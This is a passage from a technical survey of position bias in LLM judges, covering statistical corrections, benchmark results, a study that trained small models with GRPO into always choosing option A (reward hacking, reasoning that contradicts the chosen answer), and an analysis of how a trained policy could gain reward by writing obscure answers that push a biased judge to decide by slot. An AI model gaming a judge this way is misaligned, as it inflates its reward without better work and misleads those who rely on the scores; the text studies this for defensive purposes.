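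Dropping the ties doesn't solve this problem, even though it makes the difference look larger. If W is the number of pairs that X wins in both orders, L the number it loses in both and n the total, the two win rates are

half credit: ½ + (W − L)/(2n)

flips discarded: ½ + (W − L)/[2(W + L)].

Whether an evaluator counts flipped verdicts as ties or discards them, the result depends on the same surplus of consistent wins over consistent losses, W − L, and a sign test on the consistent pairs gives the same z = (W − L)/√(W + L). Discarding the flips therefore adds no evidence. To separate close models, the evaluator needs more questions, a less biased judge or the judge's probabilities.

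### Estimating the order effect

An evaluator can estimate the order effect together with the quality of the answers instead of cancelling it. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons in which the order matters. In their model, coming first multiplies a competitor's strength by a constant. A bonus of 0.8 on the logistic scale corresponds to a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2.

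Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply this model to many judges at once. Each judge k has its own score sₖᵢ for every competitor i and its own order effect bₖ. The log-odds that it prefers i to j are

sₖᵢ − sₖⱼ + bₖ if i comes first, and

sₖᵢ − sₖⱼ − bₖ if i comes second.

For a single pair, this is the logistic model above, with d equal to the difference between the two scores. A program finds the scores and order effects that make the observed verdicts most probable. The evaluator can then rank the competitors by their scores, which no longer include the advantage of being shown in a particular position.

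The order effect can sometimes be estimated without judging every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C and C with A, with the first-named model in the first slot each time. The log-odds of the judge choosing the first slot are 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6, which sum to 1.2. A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A must add up to zero, so 1.2 is three times the order effect, and the order effect is 0.4.

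Cai and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. The comparisons must connect all the competitors, and in at least one closed loop of comparisons, the order effects must not cancel out. To check a loop, the evaluator goes around it, adding one for each comparison in which the current competitor was shown first and subtracting one for each in which it was shown second. The order effects don't cancel if the total isn't zero. A pair judged in both orders is the shortest such loop, and one such pair is enough in principle, although a precise estimate needs many more.

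The condition fails for a benchmark that compares every model only with one fixed opponent and always puts that opponent in the same slot. The comparisons form no loops, so a strong opponent and a judge that favours the opponent's slot would produce the same verdicts. The models can still be ranked against each other if, as the statistical model assumes, the same slot bonus applies to all of them. But no calculation on these data can determine whether a given model is better than the opponent.

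Cai and colleagues also warn against fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to averages over both orders. Log-odds must add up in that model, so if A leads B and B leads C by the same amount, A must lead C by twice that amount. Averaged probabilities break this rule. With a bonus of 0.8, a true lead of 1 looks like 0.87 after averaging, and a true lead of 2 looks like 1.78 instead of the 1.73 needed for the log-odds to add up. That error is small, but with a bonus of 2 the same leads look like 0.45 and 1.05, and the second is well over twice the first. Half credit is therefore safe for comparing one pair of models but can distort a ranking of many models when the judge is very biased.

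Removing the order effect doesn't make the scores match human preferences, so *DIAL* has a second stage. It looks for a pattern of scores that the judges share and the main ways they differ, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to find the combination of these patterns that best fits human preferences. To rank 20 models from human votes alone, the evaluator must estimate 19 independent scores. If three patterns are enough to describe human preferences, the evaluator must estimate only three numbers, and with n votes the expected error falls from roughly 19/(2n) to 3/(2n). If people have preferences that no combination of the patterns can express, some error will remain however many votes are collected, so the method gives the judges less weight when the human data conflict with the judges' scores.

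*BayesJudge* models ties as well. For each pair it estimates a preference θ for answer A over answer B and a tie parameter τ, and for each judge a position bias β. When A comes first, the probabilities of A, a tie and B are proportional to

e^(θ + β), e^τ and e^(−θ − β).

When B comes first, β changes sign in both places. Suppose A is somewhat better, with θ at 0.5 and τ at 0, and β is −0.57, the study's estimate for GPT-4o-mini. A then wins 31% of the time from the first slot and 68% from the second. The judge declares a tie 33% of the time when A is first and 23% when A is second, so in this model slot bias changes the tie rate too.

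Judging in both orders lets the evaluator separate the preference from the bias. The log-odds of A against B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. A quarter of their sum is θ, and a quarter of their difference is β. In the example, the log-odds are −0.14 and 2.14, which again give θ = 0.5 and β = −0.57. With only the first order, the evaluator would know θ + β but not how much of it is bias. The tie parameter cancels in these log-odds, so ties don't affect the result.

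An evaluator also cannot estimate τ unless the data include a tie option. If 60% of forced choices go to A, there may have been no real ties, or half of the cases may have been ties that raters had to split between A and B. *BayesJudge* therefore uses tie labels from human raters as well as swapped verdicts from the judges. It also estimates how often each rater confuses the three labels. For each pair, it gives probabilities for A, a tie and B, and updates them as new verdicts arrive.

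All of these models assume that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair they cover. That may not hold, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bias was much stronger on DevBench than on MT-Bench. An estimate from one task could therefore correct too much or too little on another, as could a single estimate for both short and long answers. Half credit doesn't need this assumption because it compares the judge's two verdicts on the same pair. A model of the order effect is most useful when many pairs appear in only one order, or when some competitors appear first more often than others. It adds little if the evaluator has verdicts in both orders for every pair and wants only a win rate.

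### What an order swap cannot detect

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes a swap test perfectly. In the logistic model, a preference for length adds to d, and every method above treats d as quality. Averaging, discarding flips and estimating b all leave the length preference in the result. If X is one point worse than Y but the judge adds three points for its length, X appears two points better in both orders.

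Judges do have such preferences. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. *Judging the Judges* found a stronger effect of formatting in more recent models. It gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain text was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Applying the tie rule changed these figures by at most 0.06.

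Part of this preference could be reasonable, because Markdown can make text easier to read. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, though the gap is wide for most of the model judges.

The study reports position biases of no more than 0.04 for the same models, but its test is too limited to support calling them negligible. The test used identical copies of an answer, for which a tie is the obvious verdict, and a judge that passes it can still favor an answer because of its position when the answers differ. Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate of 32.8% under the tie rule suggests that this happens. Even so, based on these figures, an evaluator who corrects only for order may leave the larger bias uncorrected.

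A judge can also be consistently wrong about facts. The judges Zheng and colleagues tested were most consistent on mathematics and coding, where the same answer won in both orders in 86% of cases, compared with 42% for writing. Yet in a separate test on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Asking it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and showing it a reference solution it had written independently reduced it to 3. Both changes give the judge a better basis for its verdict, which swapping the order of the answers can't do.

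Higher consistency also does not guarantee higher accuracy. Zheng and colleagues warned that the three sample judgments that raised GPT-4's swap consistency to 77.5% might not make it more accurate and could introduce new biases. Results for GPT-3.5 give some support to the concern about new biases. Its consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but it switched from favouring the first slot to favouring the second. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often with the samples in its prompt as without them.

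## Models that always choose the same position

An always-first model chooses the first option regardless of the options' content. As a judge, it would have the largest possible position bias. Any model that picks from a list can fail this way, including one answering multiple-choice questions. On some common measures, an always-first model is indistinguishable from a random guesser, and on others it looks reliable.

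Suppose both models judge pairs in which only one answer is right. The right answer comes first in half of the pairs, and neither model can declare a tie.

| Measure | Always-first model | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one order | 50% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat stability | 100% | 50% |
| Swap consistency | 0% | 50% |
| Correct in both orders | 0% | 25% |

A model that guesses by coin toss picks the right answer in both orders with probability 1/4 and the wrong answer in both orders with probability 1/4, so on average it picks the same answer both times on half of the pairs. A model that always chooses the first position changes its answer after every swap, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders on each pair.

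Cohen's kappa measures how far a model agrees with the labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which model and label agree, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the model's verdicts had nothing to do with the labels. If the model picks the first slot in a share a of pairs and the right answer is first in a share q, then

pₑ = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

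For an always-first model, a is 1, so pₑ equals q. Its accuracy also equals q, so its kappa is zero. A kappa of zero means the verdicts contain no information about the answers. The guesser also has a kappa of zero, so kappa alone cannot distinguish the two failures.

Counting contradictions as ties worth half credit also hides the difference between the always-first model and the guesser. The always-first model contradicts itself on every pair, so the win rate is exactly 50%. The guesser contradicts itself on about half of the pairs and splits the rest about evenly, so its win rate also averages 50%. Over 400 pairs, the guesser's win rate would usually fall between 46.5% and 53.5%.

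Repeat stability separates the two models, but the one that always chooses the first position gets the perfect score. Norman and colleagues found milder cases of this in judges that were both very stable and very biased.

### When the right answer usually comes first

If the right answer comes first in 80% of pairs, a model that always chooses the first answer is right 80% of the time, while a random guesser is right 50% of the time. The first model's kappa is still zero, so an evaluator who reports kappa alongside accuracy would notice the problem.

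That safeguard fails when the right answer always comes first. Norman and colleagues describe such a case in RewardBench, where the standard loader (the code that turns the benchmark's pairs into prompts) puts every preferred answer in slot A. A judge that always picks slot A would be right on all 2,981 pairs. Every judge is right exactly when it picks slot A, so its accuracy is a. Because q is 1, pₑ is also a, and kappa is zero for every judge that makes at least one mistake, whether it is an excellent judge or a coin toss. For a perfect judge, the formula gives 0/0.

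The researchers fixed this by randomizing the slots for each pair, with a fixed seed so that others can reproduce the order. RewardBench's official script for language-model judges does the same. With random slots, kappa ranged from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had predicted values no higher than 0.05 because they expected the one-sided labels to remain. A near-zero kappa would have resulted from the prompt layout, but could easily have been mistaken for a finding about the judges.

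A judge that always picks the first answer can score above 50% if the better answer usually comes first. Randomizing the order brings its accuracy down to 50%, but that score doesn't reveal the bias, because a judge that can't tell the answers apart also scores 50%.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much position bias a random order can hide. The paper introduces Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a list of criteria for a question and a second model uses the list to compare two answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it and four other judges with the pairs in one fixed order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows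 exact instructions.

| Judge | First fixed order | Second fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

In random order, RRM-7B and the DeepSeek version of RM-R1-7B have the same accuracy, which is consistent with guessing. In the fixed orders, RM-R1-7B's results are still consistent with guessing, but RRM-7B's accuracy differs by 46.2 points between the two orders. RRM-7B must therefore have been right in only one order on at least 46.2% of the pairs, and right in both on at most 29.6%.

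A rough calculation suggests that RRM-7B's verdicts here depend little on the answers. If the right answers all share one slot in each fixed order, and the judge picks its favoured slot regardless of content on some share of the pairs, that share would be 46.2%. On the other 53.8%, the judge would be right 55% of the time (29.6/53.8), barely better than chance. Other mixtures fit the same numbers, and the direction of the bias is unknown because the paper doesn't specify which slot held the right answers.

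RRM-7B did almost as badly on IFBench, another test of following exact instructions, where it scored 30.2% in one order and 74.2% in the other. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, it scored 73.9% and 82.1%. The same judge can almost always choose the same slot on a task it can't do, but show much less position bias on an easier one.

Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied by an average of 1.3 points across the three arrangements on six test sets, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to shuffling the order of the answers during training. That is plausible, but they did not train a version on unshuffled pairs for comparison. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned from worked examples without reinforcement learning, varied by only 2.5 points, so most of the gap between Rubric-ARM and RRM-7B probably has another cause.

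### Training a model to choose A

These judges were already biased when they were tested, so the tests can't show how a model comes to choose by position. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the failure deliberately in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They took questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, and had GPT-4.1-mini write three wrong options for each, based on common mistakes. This gave 1,266 four-option questions for training and 135 for testing.

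They then trained ten small open models on two versions of the same questions, one where the right option was always A and a control with shuffled options. Every label was correct in both versions. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

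The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits the size of each change. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing power.

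In the always-A version, suppose six of eight answers end in A and get a reward of 1, while the other two get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the answers ending in A have an advantage of about 0.58 and the others about −1.73. Only the final letter affects these numbers, so an answer that reached A by working out the sum gets the same advantage as one that guessed A. Mishra and colleagues also rewarded the correct format, but not the quality of the reasoning.

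The training stages may have encouraged guessing. The models first answered with only a letter, then with a letter followed by reasoning, and in the last stage with reasoning before the letter. In the first two stages, a model had to choose before it could write out any arithmetic, and choosing A is much easier than solving a word problem in one step. The researchers didn't test a version without these stages.

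A model that always chooses A should score about 25% on the 135 test questions when the options are shuffled. The table gives the two clearest examples. The A-rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses A.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | A-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled options | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Right option always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shuffled options | 82% | 26% |
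| Llama-3.1-8B | Right option always A | 31% | 94% |

With balanced options, chance agreement is 25%, so Llama's kappa falls from about 0.76 to 0.08. During training, neither its reward nor its accuracy would have revealed the preference for A, because A was always correct. The control used the same questions, algorithm and output format, which rules them out as causes. The researchers also tracked the A-rate on shuffled questions throughout training and saw it climb, so the preference was not simply present from the start.

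### Right number, wrong letter

Some of the models still did the arithmetic. In one test question, juice box A costs 4 dollars, B costs 5 dollars more than A, and C costs 7 dollars more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated prices of 9 and 11 dollars and a difference of 2, which was option D, but then selected option A, which was 3.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A program checked for responses in which the last number in the reasoning was correct but the selected option was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini compared the reasoning with a verified solution. The table gives the share of all test questions on which each method found decoupling.

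| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always-A training | GPT-4.1-mini, shuffled training | GPT-4.1-mini, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

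Both methods found a sharp rise in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the questions. If the 65.9% for Qwen2.5-3B is right, the model solved nearly every problem on which it chose the wrong option, but the number check found this on fewer than one question in five. The number check can miss sound reasoning that ends with another number. GPT-4.1-mini seems to overreport decoupling, at least in weak models, since it reported it in 31.1% of Gemma-3-1B's answers even after shuffled training.

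Llama-3.1-8B's results also suggest that always-A training damaged more than the model's choice of final letter. The model answered 82% of the questions correctly after shuffled training but got 69% wrong after always-A training. Even the generous method found correct reasoning behind fewer than half of those errors. The model's written reasoning had probably become worse or shorter, though the checks may have missed some correct work.

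### Transfer and retraining

After always-A training, the models also chose A more often on subjects that were not part of that training. They answered 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 27% of them on average after shuffled training and on 77% after always-A training. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose from 34% to 82%. With 50 questions, the margin of error is roughly 11 to 13 points, so chance can't explain increases of this size.

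Another test asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. With the killing option at A, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 4% of 50 attempts, as did the version with shuffled training. The version trained to always choose A chose killing in 84% of attempts, but never did so when the researchers swapped the options. It was choosing by position, not from a preference for killing. If the researchers had run only the second order, the model would have seemed to prefer honest work.

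This is a single prompt, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 4% to 26%.

To test whether the habit was reversible, Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. On the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-3B recovered well, and the number check no longer detected any decoupling, but Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only partly, with decoupling still at 17.8%. On MMLU, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, and two Llama-3.2-3B runs chose it 76% and 72% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose the killing option in 70% of attempts when that option was labelled A. A model can therefore do much better on the kind of question used to retrain it and still keep choosing A on other kinds.

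GRPO may slow the recovery. According to *DAPO* (2025), when every answer in a group earns the same reward, each has zero advantage, so the model learns nothing from that group. If a model chooses A 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will be all A's. The answers in such a group all earn the same correctness reward, whether or not A is right. Shuffled questions can therefore correct the habit only in the few groups where the model chooses another letter. This follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it as an explanation of their results.

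### Why some models resisted

The larger Qwen2.5 models kept a high accuracy and a low A-rate under the same always-A reward. Zero advantages could also explain this. If a model solves a question on every attempt, it earns the full reward each time, so the question gives the model no training signal. Only the questions it sometimes gets wrong would push it towards A, and a strong model has fewer of those.

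Llama-3.1-8B is hard to explain this way. It collapsed even though it could learn to answer 82% of the questions correctly, while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not collapse. Differences in the models' skill before training, or in how readily each outputs A when uncertain, might explain this. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are vulnerable, and their results support this conclusion.

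The training algorithm could also matter. *DAPO* discards questions on which all answers in a group are right or all are wrong, and samples others until the batch is full. This makes training more efficient, but if the right option were always at A, it would concentrate training on questions a strong model can't yet solve reliably, where choosing A would increase its reward. Nobody has shown that the larger Qwen models would still avoid learning to always choose A under those conditions.

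Developers who train judges have a more direct defence. *MJ1* (2026) describes an earlier judge, J1, that was rewarded only if it picked the right answer in both orders. Under that reward, an always-first judge would score zero and a random guesser would average 0.25. But if every attempt scores zero, GRPO again has no training signal. *MJ1* adds a consistency reward to a correctness reward and puts answers from both orders into one group of 64. An always-first judge would be right in one half of the group and wrong in the other, so the advantages would differ and training would discourage choosing the first slot in the order where it is wrong. *J4R* (2025) also uses a variant of GRPO to train a judge to be independent of order, and reports that both consistency and accuracy improved.

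Mishra and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the right option was always at A. Always choosing A then earns the full reward, which is more than a model that sometimes miscalculates can earn by solving the questions. If the right option were at A only 60% of the time, a model that solves 80% of the questions would lose reward by always choosing A, though it could still gain by choosing A whenever it was stuck. An imperfect pattern like this might produce a partial preference for A, but the researchers didn't test one. The models were also small, and with 135 test questions, an accuracy of 31% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Because option A was always listed first, the results can't separate a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

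The experiment also had no pairwise judge. The reward came from an answer key, and the model chose among four options that it had not written. The closest parallel is a judge trained on comparisons in which the preferred answer always comes first, as in the RewardBench loader. A policy that writes answers for a judge is different because it chooses the words of its answer but usually not the position.

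## How a model trained to win comparisons could profit from order bias

If a program randomly assigns a policy's answers to slots in the judge's prompt, a bias towards one slot helps the policy as often as it hurts, so the policy seems to have nothing to gain from it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* calls an order-dependent judge's output a "spurious reward signal", but errors that average out would add noise to training without pushing the policy in a wrong direction.

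### Three premises behind the case for random order

The argument that random order makes the bias harmless rests on three premises:

1. The program assigns the slot independently of the answer.
2. The policy cannot learn or influence its slot.
3. The size of the bias does not depend on what the policy writes.

If all three hold, better answers still earn more. Let d be the quality advantage of the policy's answer over its opponent, and b the judge's bonus for the first slot. In the logistic model from the discussion of the tie rule, the answer wins with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second. With random order, its expected reward is

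R = ½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

Both terms rise with d, and nothing the policy writes can change b or the two weights of ½, so it can raise R only by writing a better answer. This holds for any function, not just the logistic, that makes a better answer more likely to win from either slot.

The first premise can fail by accident, for example if a program lists the shorter answer first and the judge adds 3 points to whichever answer comes first. An answer that is one point worse than its opponent but always shorter then receives σ(−1 + 3), or 0.88, while an answer as good as its opponent averages 0.50 in a random slot. The policy would learn to write short answers even though length itself doesn't affect the judge's scores.

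Some non-random placements don't cause this harm. If a program numbers the eight answers in a group and always puts the lower number first, answer 1 gets the first slot in all seven of its comparisons and answer 8 gets it in none. If all eight answers are equally good and the first slot carries a bonus of 3, the expected reward is 0.95 for answer 1 and 0.05 for answer 8. Those rewards are badly wrong, but the policy can't learn anything from the error because an answer's number has nothing to do with its text.

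The second premise normally holds, because the policy writes its answer before the program picks a slot. It fails when the slot never changes, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, which always puts the policy's answer in slot A. Training then reinforces whatever text wins from slot A, even if the policy has no information about the judge's prompt.

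### Does the bias depend on the text?

The third premise is the most doubtful. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes position bias as dependent on the task and strongest when the two answers are close in quality. If so, a policy could increase the bias by writing answers closer in quality to the answers they are compared with.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because most of it is flip rates, which rise on close pairs even if the bonus the judge gives for position stays the same.

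The tests by Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the bonus b. If each fixed order puts all the right answers in one slot, half the difference between the log-odds of the two accuracies gives b, and half their sum gives d, the advantage the judge assigns to the right answer.

| Judge | Test | Accuracy in the two orders | Implied d | Implied size of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | PPE-IFEval | 29.6%, 75.8% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
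| RRM-7B | RewardBench chat | 73.9%, 82.1% | 1.28 | 0.24 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | PPE-IFEval | 54.8%, 50.4% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | InfoBench | 81.8%, 69.9% | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | PPE-IFEval | 52.8%, 54.7% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | InfoBench | 78.3%, 68.4% | 1.03 | 0.26 |

RRM-7B fits the survey's description: its bonus is about four times as large on the test where it can hardly tell the answers apart. Both versions of RM-R1-7B show the opposite pattern, with almost no order effect on PPE-IFEval, where they seem to guess, and a clear one on InfoBench, another test of instruction following. These numbers are approximate because the calculation treats all pairs in a test as equally hard, but a constant bonus fits none of the three judges well.

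The bias therefore appears to vary with what the judge reads, though not always in the same direction. These tests also differ in their questions, which a policy doesn't choose. A proper test of the third premise would keep the question and the quality of the answers fixed, and vary only how easy the answers are to compare.

### What it pays to obscure a difference

The logistic model can show what a policy would gain if the third premise failed. The figures in this part are derived from that model, not measured. Suppose the policy can write an answer that makes the judge rely more on order, raising b from 0 to 3 but leaving d unchanged. The table gives the expected reward for an answer one point worse than its opponent and for an answer one point better.

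| Procedure | Worse answer, b = 0 | Worse answer, b = 3 | Better answer, b = 0 | Better answer, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the favoured slot | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Always in the other slot | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Random order, or both orders with half credit for ties | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Both orders, only double wins count | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

A bonus of 3 is large. It would make the judge pick the first of two equally good answers 95% of the time. Some judges have a bias close to that or larger. Ignoring ties, *BayesJudge*'s estimates for news summaries correspond on the same scale to bonuses of about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all for the second slot.

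Obscuring the difference raises the worse answer's reward from 0.27 to 0.45 under both random order and half credit. Without any bias, the policy would have to improve its answer by 0.8 points to get the same reward. With b at 3, the policy could even let quality fall, since an answer that obscures the difference can be 2.9 points worse than its opponent and still get 0.27, the same reward as a clear answer only one point worse.

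Always putting the model's answer in the favoured slot creates a much stronger incentive, because the reward then rises to 0.88. With random order, R stays below 0.5 when d is negative, however large b becomes, so order bias alone can never make a worse answer win more than half of its comparisons. This limit doesn't apply when the answer is always in the favoured slot.

The incentive reverses when the policy's answer is the better one. With random order, an answer that is one point ahead loses reward when the judge relies more on order, so the policy gains by making the advantage clear. A policy that has to beat strong reference answers is therefore usually behind and could gain from obscurity, while one that faces a weak opponent gains from clarity.

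When the judge compares a policy's own attempts with one another, the two incentives balance. For every answer that is a point behind, another is a point ahead, and a larger b helps the first as much as it hurts the second. Habitually writing obscurely would therefore gain the policy nothing on average. The policy could still benefit by writing obscurely only on questions where its answer is likely to be one of the weaker attempts.

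Knowing the slot would also help the policy. If it could write obscurely in the favoured slot and clearly in the other, its worse answer would earn an average of (0.88 + 0.27)/2, or 0.57, which is above the limit for random order. The second premise therefore matters more when the third fails.

Counting only double wins removes the incentive to be obscure in this example, because obscurity lowers the worse answer's reward from 0.07 to 0.02. The obscure answer still wins easily from the favoured slot, but it almost never wins from the other. This protection depends on the judge following the order when it can't tell the answers apart. If the judge instead guesses independently each time, obscurity raises the worse answer's rate of double wins from 7% to 25%.

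An unbiased judge that could no longer see any difference between the answers would pick the worse one with probability 0.50, slightly more than the 0.45 above. So when the order is random, a model gains from obscuring the difference because this confuses the judge, whether or not the judge has a position bias. Order bias adds a further incentive when the slot is fixed, known to the policy, or related to the text.

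### A weaker reward for improvement

A strong bias does damage even if the policy can't influence it. The reward's response to a small improvement in quality is the slope of R. At equal quality, that slope is

σ(b)[1 − σ(b)],

which is 0.25 with no bias and 0.045 with a bonus of 3, about 5.5 times smaller. An improvement of half a point raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.62 with an unbiased judge, but only to 0.52 with the biased one. Randomising the order does not restore the lost response, because the slope is the same in both slots and so is their average. A mild bias costs much less. With a bonus of 0.8, the slope is 0.21.

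GRPO and similar algorithms subtract the group's average reward from each reward, which cancels part of the bias. If all answers in a group face the same opponent from the same slot, the bias raises or lowers all their rewards, and subtracting the average removes the shared part. The bias also makes rewards less sensitive to answer quality, and subtracting the average doesn't correct this. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores some of the sensitivity.

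Suppose half of a large group is as good as the opponent and the other half is one point worse. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, and the verdicts in the two orders are independent. The last column shows the gap between the two halves' average GRPO advantages.

| Judge and order | Reward, equally good | Reward, one point worse | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
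| No bias, one verdict | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| b = 3, whole group in the favoured slot | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| b = 3, whole group in the other slot | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| b = 3, random slot for each answer | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| b = 3, both orders averaged | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Randomly choosing a new slot for each answer gives the weakest signal per verdict. Most wins then reflect only the judge's preference for a slot, and subtracting the group average can't remove this effect because it differs from answer to answer. Using one slot for the whole group removes this noise. Averaging the verdicts from both orders works better still, but takes twice as many calls.

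With a shared slot and only eight answers per group, about half of the groups in the favoured slot would contain only wins, and about three quarters of those in the other slot would contain only losses. The policy learns nothing from such groups, so a real run would gain less from a shared slot than the table suggests.

The baseline also doesn't cancel a bias that only one answer creates. Suppose every attempt is one point worse than the opponent, and all earn 0.27 except an obscure one that raises b to 3. In the favoured slot, the obscure attempt earns 0.88. It keeps nearly all of its 0.61 lead over the others because one attempt hardly changes the group's average. In the other slot, it falls 0.25 behind. Its average lead is 0.18 whether each prompt or each answer gets a random slot.

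### How training systems handle order

Lee and colleagues, who found position bias particularly common in smaller models, dealt with it before the policy's training began. They had a language model compare answers in both orders and used the averaged preferences as labels. Averaging prevents an overall advantage for either position, but it also moves the labels for order-dependent pairs towards 50%, so a reward learned from them is less sensitive to quality.

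Xu and colleagues randomise the order of the answers when they collect rewards, expecting this to reduce position bias in the policy's training. By the three-premise argument, they are right if the bias doesn't depend on the text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, instead fixes the slot for each prompt so that order bias cancels within a GRPO group. This is sensible in the logistic model, though it cancels only the shared lift.

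*Reasoning over mathematical objects* averages the scores from both orders. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 56 calls, four times as many as comparing them with one common opponent. Averaging creates the same incentives as half credit, so a worse answer could still gain from being obscure but could not score above 50%. The paper's main mathematics experiments used a judge that scored answers one at a time, so their good results don't show how well averaging works.

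*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule to train a model for creative writing in Chinese. The judge compares each answer with another picked at random from the same group. The answer gets a reward of 1 if it scores higher "in all voting conditions" and −1 otherwise. The reward formula doesn't show whether the votes include both orders. If they do, this is the double-win rule, and an answer can't benefit from a favoured slot. If they only repeat the same order, they reduce noise but leave the order bias in the reward.

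Their method also limits the damage from a strong bias by dropping any prompt for which the absolute value of the group's average reward is above 0.6, which happens when more than 80% of the answers win or more than 80% lose. If all the answers in a group were equally good and in the favoured slot, a bonus above about 1.4 would push the expected win rate above 80%. Training would then skip most of the prompts on which order almost entirely decides the outcome, but a smaller bias would still affect it.

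To train their own judge, Jia and colleagues first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders. Claude scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. They then fine-tuned their judge on the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, but the resulting judge favored the second answer. Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs brought the share of comparisons in which it chose the first answer close to 50%.

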